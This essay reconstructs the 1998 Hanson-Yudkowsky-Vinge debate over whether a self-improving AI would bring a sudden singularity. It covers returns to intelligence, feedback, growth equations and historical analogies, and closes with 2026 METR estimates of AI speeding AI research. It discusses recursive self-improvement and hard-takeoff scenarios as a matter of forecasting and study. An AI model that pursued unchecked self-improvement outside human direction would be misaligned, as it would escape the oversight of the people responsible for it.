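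### The engineer who gets 1% smarter

In his own comment on Vinge, Hanson tried to reconstruct the missing argument. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. They assume that intelligence speeds up all mental work, and that each 1% gain is no harder than the last. If the first gain takes a week, each later one takes slightly less time than the one before, and the infinite series is over in 101 weeks. But if each gain is 1% harder to find than the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, and every step takes a week.

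Hanson expected the task to get harder because a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first. He had four pieces of evidence:

- Schools teach the most valuable ideas first. Students learn how to learn, but extra schooling eventually adds less and less to their productivity.
- Factory workers improve more slowly with time, following a power law. If the time needed per item falls by 20% whenever total output doubles, a worker gets the first saving after one more item and the tenth only after 512 more.
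- Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise was steady and did not accelerate.
- Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks had got harder too.

The first two cases are weak comparisons for a self-improving machine. A student who learns better study habits still has the same brain, and a factory worker is practising a task that somebody else designed. Chip design is a much closer comparison, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. Better tools and larger teams roughly kept pace with the growing difficulty, but the engineers themselves didn't improve as fast as the chips, so we can't tell from this case what would happen if they did.

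Hanson also argued from economics that if minds suddenly calculated twice as fast, some kinds of production would get cheaper and world output would jump once, but output need not grow any faster afterward. This is right if calculation is an ordinary input to production. If the faster minds do research, however, new ideas also arrive faster, and growth could stay higher for a long time unless ideas quickly became harder to find. Hanson did suspect that growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger. But this had been happening for millennia, so he thought it justified expecting only the acceleration that history already showed.

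Two other commentators discussed the shape of the growth curve. Gregory Benford wrote that a simple "resistive term" in the equations removes any singularity, and that the real world always supplies one, such as a breakdown or a loss of power. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form this resistance took, and that some apparent barriers might be misconceptions. Mitchell Porter suggested modelling the process directly, by assuming some relationship between how hard it is to increase intelligence and the resources of the mind attempting it, though he warned of "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

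### More's Surge

Max More questioned two assumptions that he found in Vinge's account:

1. Once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically.
2. Once superintelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, and he accepted that engineers could then easily make it run faster. But he argued that even a very fast human-level mind would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results, and would still have a limited imagination and trouble following long chains of reasoning. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not raised anyone's intelligence above that level, and he saw no reason why AIs should do better. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can divide up the thinking.

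More disputed the second assumption. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity gains to appear. He concluded that a lone superintelligence would make little difference to overall growth, though millions of fast minds working together could bring rapid improvements. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

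More's comparison with cognitive scientists leaves out an important difference. Scientists can't copy a brain, change one part and test the result the same afternoon, but an AI could perhaps do this with its own program. His point about experiments is stronger, since faster thought does not shorten a test that takes a month. His objection to the second assumption concerns what a superintelligence could do to the world, so a person could accept the objection and still expect the machine's intelligence to rise within days. The lone machine he described might soon be one of many, because its owner could copy it onto as much hardware as they could afford.

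Vinge replied to More about the speed of the transition in a few lines. He still expected it to be very fast, for the reasons he had given Bostrom, but said a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called More's first doubt the best objection anyone had raised. He strengthened it by adding that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck for every kind of mind. Anyone who had to guess where AIs would get stuck could therefore reasonably pick the human level.

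Yudkowsky gave two reasons for doubting this guess. First, genes build a brain that can tune itself but can't redesign itself, so the similarity among humans is poor evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. Second, an AI with every human ability would also do routine work at a computer's speed, so it would already be well beyond "human-equivalent" and would have far more programming skill than it needed to improve human-quality abilities.

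The second reason depends on which abilities AI gains last. An AI that can write code very well but can't judge which research ideas are worth pursuing may still get stuck where More expected.

Yudkowsky predicted that a seed AI would stall below the human level when it had to understand its own architecture. It would then make a sharp "snap" past human intelligence, stopping only when it was clever enough to design very fast ways of manufacturing new hardware. With exactly the wrong amount of computing power, it might hover near the human level for up to ten years. He had made a bolder claim in his earlier comment on Vinge, where he said that the final stage could take a fraction of a second.

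### Faster processors and faster growth

Vinge argued that self-improvement would be fast by comparing natural selection, human thought and faster simulations. Hanson restated his argument as the testable claim that progress speeds up when processors do. If growth in world product is the right measure of progress, two facts count against this claim. Growth increased greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster. Processors then became enormously faster, but growth changed little.

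Hal Finney replied that computer simulations can be larger and more detailed than anything a mind can hold, as well as faster. He thought there might be a threshold below which simulations make little difference. He argued that the world's machines still had only a tiny fraction of the computing power of its brains, but that if trends continued, they would supply most of the total within a few decades. If programmers could then give them problem-solving methods as good as human ones, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a factor of thousands or millions.

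Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, it was doubling only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney thought laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would race ahead while others held back, and the strain might end in disaster. Hanson said economic growth had long been like this, with always more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

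Finney's threshold is a good answer to Hanson's second problem, because an input that makes up a tiny share of the total can grow for decades without much effect. Hanson's model of machine labour, which he announced on the same list before the end of the month, works similarly: cheaper computers barely affect growth until they can replace workers, and then the economy starts to double every 18 months. But Hanson was right that this growth would be much slower than a transition that takes hours or weeks.

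Vinge said little more about timing. On 15 September he ranked the possibilities, while remarking that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff in a system of many small distributed parts. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage very complex software. Two routes tied for third: the amplification of human intelligence, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a kind of global superorganism, probably with a very gentle takeoff.

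Vinge's ranking is odd because it puts the fastest transition first and no transition second. The ranking makes sense if everything depends on one uncertain question, whether programmers can organise powerful hardware into a mind, but Vinge did not argue that it does.

Hanson had wanted Vinge to "flesh out and defend his claims". On 11 September he wrote that if Vinge couldn't or wouldn't do so, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Five days later Hanson said that trying to focus the discussion on Vinge had been a mistake. Vinge had strong opinions about speed but was not willing to elaborate on them. Hanson compared him to Drexler, who in Hanson's view had expressed dramatic opinions about the pace of nanotechnology in private but had never defended them in public.

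Yudkowsky did not see why Vinge's absence mattered. He complained that Hanson was asking about a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event with facts that anyone could discuss. He offered his own model of a seed AI for others to criticize.

### Breakthroughs and bottlenecks

Hanson had already begun to attack it. On 8 September Hanson asked where Yudkowsky got his conclusions, if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown. People had been improving themselves for a very long time. A six-year-old calls someone smart for knowing and doing many things, and by that standard people today are vastly smarter than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson drew three lessons from this history, and said that attempts to write AI programs had taught much the same ones:

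1. Smarter creatures can carry out any given improvement more easily, but they use up the easy, large improvements first.
2. Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no creature improves by itself.
3. Easy, large improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from the accumulation of many small ones.

He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy, large improvements when nothing else had.

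Yudkowsky saw "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" in history. In evolution, long periods of stability end in sudden leaps, and he called the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, a very sharp event. He thought AI research had likewise produced a few big wins among many useless failures. The wins he named were a speech-understanding program called HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, a program called Copycat that found analogies, and Lenat's EURISKO.

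Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most of AI's progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was plainly false, which suggested that programmers also needed years to collect many small insights.

Yudkowsky promptly wrote a sentence or so for each of his five big wins. He also cited general relativity, whose central idea takes only two sentences to state but years to understand. He called it one very complex insight into a structure that consists mostly of smaller ones. This concedes much of Hanson's point, since the two sentences are of little use to a physicist without years of preparation. Yudkowsky could still hold that nobody would have got far without those two sentences.

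They also disagreed about what to learn from Lenat's work on EURISKO. Lenat concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting large numbers of small pieces of knowledge. Hanson asked how anyone could read Lenat on the Cyc database and get any other impression. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong," and argued that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed when he relied on many small ones. Hanson defended Lenat's conclusion again in 2008, in "I Heart CYC".

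Large language models partly support both sides. Peter McCluskey doubted Yudkowsky's list at the time, pointing out that research on neural networks had begun in the 1940s and that it was still hard to show they had brought AI any closer. Neural networks have turned out to be the important entry on that list, and their basic idea does fit in a sentence. But language models also need the huge store of knowledge that Lenat thought essential, though they get it by training on text instead of having people type it in piece by piece. Making them work well has also taken many small technical improvements.

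John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if progress did need a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. He was distinguishing the size of each discovery from the pace of discovery, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had tended to conflate. Small improvements could still produce explosive growth if they came fast enough. Hanson replied only that he would have to hear why the rate should rise so much.

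The argument about big wins continued after the formal discussion ended. Yudkowsky had cited a biologist's mathematical model in which a population adapts through a few major mutations and many minor ones. On 23 September Hanson pointed out that the model assumes a sudden change in the environment, after which the best design stays fixed. If the environment instead changes faster at some times than at others, all the gains are small. He thought that AI researchers had found most of the big ideas early, that some of the rest were waiting for better hardware, and that none was large enough to make AI programs ten times as productive on average.

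Hanson also told Yudkowsky that young people new to AI typically believe their own untested designs will change everything. Yudkowsky admitted he fitted the stereotype and hoped his "Personal Improbability Field" was strong enough to break the rule. He accepted Hanson's description of AI's past but denied that researchers had found all the big ideas they would need. He said he would expect sharp jumps even if they found no more big ideas, because of feedback.

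### When the thing improved does the improving

Yudkowsky used "feedback" to mean that a seed AI works on itself. He wrote that in human history "A" had been "optimized by B", as when natural selection improved the brain. Even if people took control of their own genes, A and B would improve each other. In a seed AI, C would improve C, and he expected a very different trajectory.

Hanson denied that this was new. Humans had changed little genetically over the past 50,000 years but a great deal culturally. A culture can change itself by choosing what its adults teach the young, which makes it as "self-enhancing" as anyone could ask. He also expected natural selection to act on AIs, since some designs would be copied more than others.

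Yudkowsky rejected the last point, arguing that a single AI that neither reproduces nor mutates at random is not evolving in the biologist's sense. On culture, he answered that evolution had made people smarter and that smarter people had then built up culture and population, but that their intelligence had not in turn improved evolution or itself.

Each was right about a different feedback loop. Human culture does improve the process that improves it, since a society that invents writing becomes better at inventing other things, but it has left the brain much as it was. Neither of them had measurements that could show how much faster the loop runs when it includes the brain as well.

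They also disagreed about what the Cro-Magnons showed. Hanson accepted that there might have been breakthroughs in a "short" time, but only short compared with a million years. He argued that these changed growth rates rather than causing sudden jumps in quantity. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He thought history supported future increases in growth rates, but not the sudden arrival of "AI gods in a few weeks".

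Yudkowsky didn't see why the number of Cro-Magnons mattered, because he was talking about a jump in intelligence, after which population and culture grew at their own pace. On this point they were arguing about different things, Hanson about what minds produced and Yudkowsky about how capable the minds were. A sharp rise in ability can take a long time to appear in output.

### Which past cases count

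On 17 September Hanson tried to settle the method first. He asked Yudkowsky to say which other processes he would accept as relevant comparisons, and offered a list:

- the evolution of the biosphere;
- recent growth in the world economy;
- learning by people and animals;
- corporations adapting to new environments;
- the growth of cities;
- the domestication of animals;
- progress in science, in AI research and in computer hardware;
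- the record of particular learning programs.

If none of them was relevant, Hanson wanted a concise statement of the theory, and he asked whether anyone else used it and what evidence could support it.

Yudkowsky replied, "None, of course." He called reasoning by analogy worthless, whether for or against the singularity, including the argument from Moore's law. He thought no one could have predicted the Cro-Magnons by extrapolating from the Neanderthals. He preferred to work out how a particular design would behave. He hypothesised that a mind about five times as intelligent as a human would very quickly develop nanotechnology and reach billions of times human intelligence. He wrote that the valid reasons for believing this were "accessible only through technical knowledge".

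Hanson, a former AI researcher, said he had enough technical knowledge to understand whatever reasons Yudkowsky offered. He also wanted Yudkowsky to define his terms. Computers were already billions of times better than people at arithmetic, so "billions of times human" meant little without a measure. Hanson suggested measuring a mind by the income it could earn solving real problems, and using growth rates to measure timing and speed. A technical argument would also have to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" precisely.

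Yudkowsky had said that Drexler, Moravec and others who worked on the relevant technologies agreed with him. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis in favour of explosive growth. Solomonoff's 1985 model, which included equations and dates, was the closest thing in print, but neither of them mentioned it in these messages. Hanson's question was reasonable, though the lack of published work may have meant mostly that few scholars had studied the subject.

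Yudkowsky had a stronger argument when he objected to picking favourable comparisons, but he had broken his own rule by using the Cro-Magnons, the printing press and the history of AI to support sudden jumps. Hanson pointed out that he was making analogies after all. Yudkowsky's list of his opponents' assumptions was also unfair to Hanson. The first was that people in the twentieth century lived at the highest attainable rate of change, but Hanson had just recommended his own study of economic history, which predicted a much higher rate.

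Yudkowsky did answer one argument directly. On 18 September Hanson returned to Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which programs design ever faster chips. Hanson observed that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computing power had not fallen correspondingly. Nor would anyone expect it to halve if the number of chip researchers doubled the following year. Yudkowsky conceded that the calculation did not describe a plausible future and said he had meant it as an introduction to feedback. It showed only that once technology affects how fast the researchers think, the historical human rate of progress no longer applies.

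He then wrote that he thought he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power, such as a good part of the existing Internet, he thought the project might take ten years. He said he believed in the singularity because he personally thought he could do it, which Hanson had no way to check.

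The same day, Yudkowsky posted an even-handed parody in the style of the King James Bible. The singularity appears to Vinge, Drexler, Hanson and Yudkowsky in turn, and each describes it in the language of his own profession. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over method again in November 2008. Hanson defended his use of general economic concepts in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", and Yudkowsky asked in "Whence Your Abstractions?" where those concepts came from.

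### The equations of late September

After the formal discussion, Hanson kept asking for an argument and finally got something close to one. In *AI big wins* (1998), he objected that positive feedback, in the ordinary sense, had existed for a long time, so mentioning it gave no reason to expect a break with history.

Yudkowsky answered with the three quantities from *Singularity Analysis*, and Hanson turned them into equations. Let P be the AI's computing power, O the degree to which its code is optimised and I its intelligence, and let a dash mark a rate of change. An AI that devoted all its time to one of them would get:

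- P′ = A(P, O, I)
- O′ = B(P, O, I)
- I′ = C(P, O, I)

The functions A, B and C describe how quickly an AI with given abilities can improve each quantity. If all three reach zero, the AI can no longer improve them.

Yudkowsky accepted this translation and simplified it by holding P and O constant. The AI makes one gain in intelligence, then uses its higher intelligence to make the next, and so on. A small total gain means the AI has hit a bottleneck, and a large one means it has had a breakthrough. He claimed that any reasonable function gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp".

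This is mathematically false. If C is one-tenth of I, every gain is 10% and intelligence grows exponentially, without levelling off or shooting to infinity. Yudkowsky gave a similar example in the same message, saying that technology grows exponentially as long as human intelligence stays constant. He thought t′ = e^t was more realistic once technology raised intelligence, and he used the same runaway equation against Hanson in 2008.

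Hanson replied that calling one equation more realistic was not an argument for it. Even if the general form t′ = a·e^(b(t + c)) was right, the growth might still take centuries. For example, if *t* starts at zero and initially rises by 0.01 a year, it reaches infinity after 100 years when *b* is 1 and after 1,000 years when *b* is 0.1. Hanson added that economists had studied many growing systems of this kind and found that letting one previously fixed factor grow does not necessarily make the whole system explode.

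Yudkowsky's better argument, made on 25 September, was that the same trick for optimising a program does not work twice, so a small gain is likely to be the last. A large gain frees enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself, which may bring another large gain. He also thought that because computers and brains work so differently, a machine's progress should look either flat or vertical on a human timescale, and that slow, steady progress would be a remarkable coincidence.

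He allowed one exception, that progress might match the human timescale if human programmers were part of the process and could work only at that pace. This exception covers much of ordinary AI development, in which people plan the experiments, buy the chips and decide what to train next. His coincidence argument applies only after machines no longer need people for the work.

Hanson put the disagreement in terms of the function C, which reduced it to the question about returns that Good's argument leaves open. He added that even growth faster than exponential may be very slow for a long time. He asked why strongly accelerating growth was more realistic, and Yudkowsky never really answered.

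Hanson then described a mechanism in which an AI works through a list of ideas for improving itself, starting with the most promising. Each idea either fails or makes the AI 10% better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out each idea more quickly. But it has already used the best ideas, so it must test more of them to find one that works, and each takes more effort. After 22 successes, it would be about eight times as capable. If the next success then took eight times as much work as the first, the AI would be progressing no faster than at the start.

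Yudkowsky answered, "Now *that's* the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Hanson pointed out that he had already made that argument in his original comment on Vinge.

Yudkowsky accepted that any one mind would use up its best ideas, and compared AI with the history of physics. Human physicists include many ordinary researchers and an occasional genius, so physics advances fairly steadily. If every physicist had the same ability, physics would stall until all of them were Newtons, race through whatever Newtons can discover, then stall again until all of them were Einsteins. A single AI would be more like this uniform group. He also pictured a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few attempts, more attempts will hardly help, and somebody else has to give a push.

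Hanson thought his argument applied equally to changes in an AI's architecture, since programmers would try the most promising designs first. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the levels the AI pushes itself through. After each jump in intelligence it can write a new list of ideas, and if it can't, it is stuck. The lists may behave as Hanson said, but explosive growth could come from how the lists and the AI change each other.

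Hanson wrote on 28 September that they seemed to be "going in circles". He agreed that a smarter AI would have new ideas, but said the same was true of the other processes on his list, which had rarely produced growth faster than exponential. He asked again for an argument that AI would be different.

Hanson had identified the central question, and Yudkowsky had argued that an explosion was possible without showing that it was likely. But Hanson's appeal to experience was also weaker than he made it sound. By his own account of economic history, the growth rate had twice risen more than a hundredfold. If growth is usually exponential but occasionally jumps to a far higher rate, past experience is a poor guide to the next change.

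The equations did not bring agreement, and Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the same points in several posts of their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky discussed the sources of sudden jumps in "Cascades, Cycles, Insight..." and made the case for feedback in "Recursive Self-Improvement", "Hard Takeoff" and "Sustained Strong Recursion". Hanson asked for the missing argument again in "What Core Argument?".

### AI's part in AI research by 2026

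METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published two analyses in November 2026 that bear on this dispute. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. For *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR used figures OpenAI had published on its base models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would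 suggest a slowdown.

METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against Hanson's use of Moore's law. Better tools had not sped up chip development, but by this estimate they have sped up AI development, so the growing difficulty of the work has not fully offset AI's help so far. Models that help build their successors are also a partial example of what Yudkowsky meant by C improving C. The loss figures are weaker evidence on both points because, by themselves, they don't show how much of the improvement was due to AI.

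The doubled pace that METR estimated is the kind of change in growth rate that Hanson said history would lead us to expect, and it is far slower than a jump within hours. An explosion requires each doubling to come sooner than the last, which a single doubling can't show. Anthropic and OpenAI are also large companies whose staff, suppliers and customers all contribute to progress, so METR's two analyses do little to weaken Hanson's claim that growth is social.
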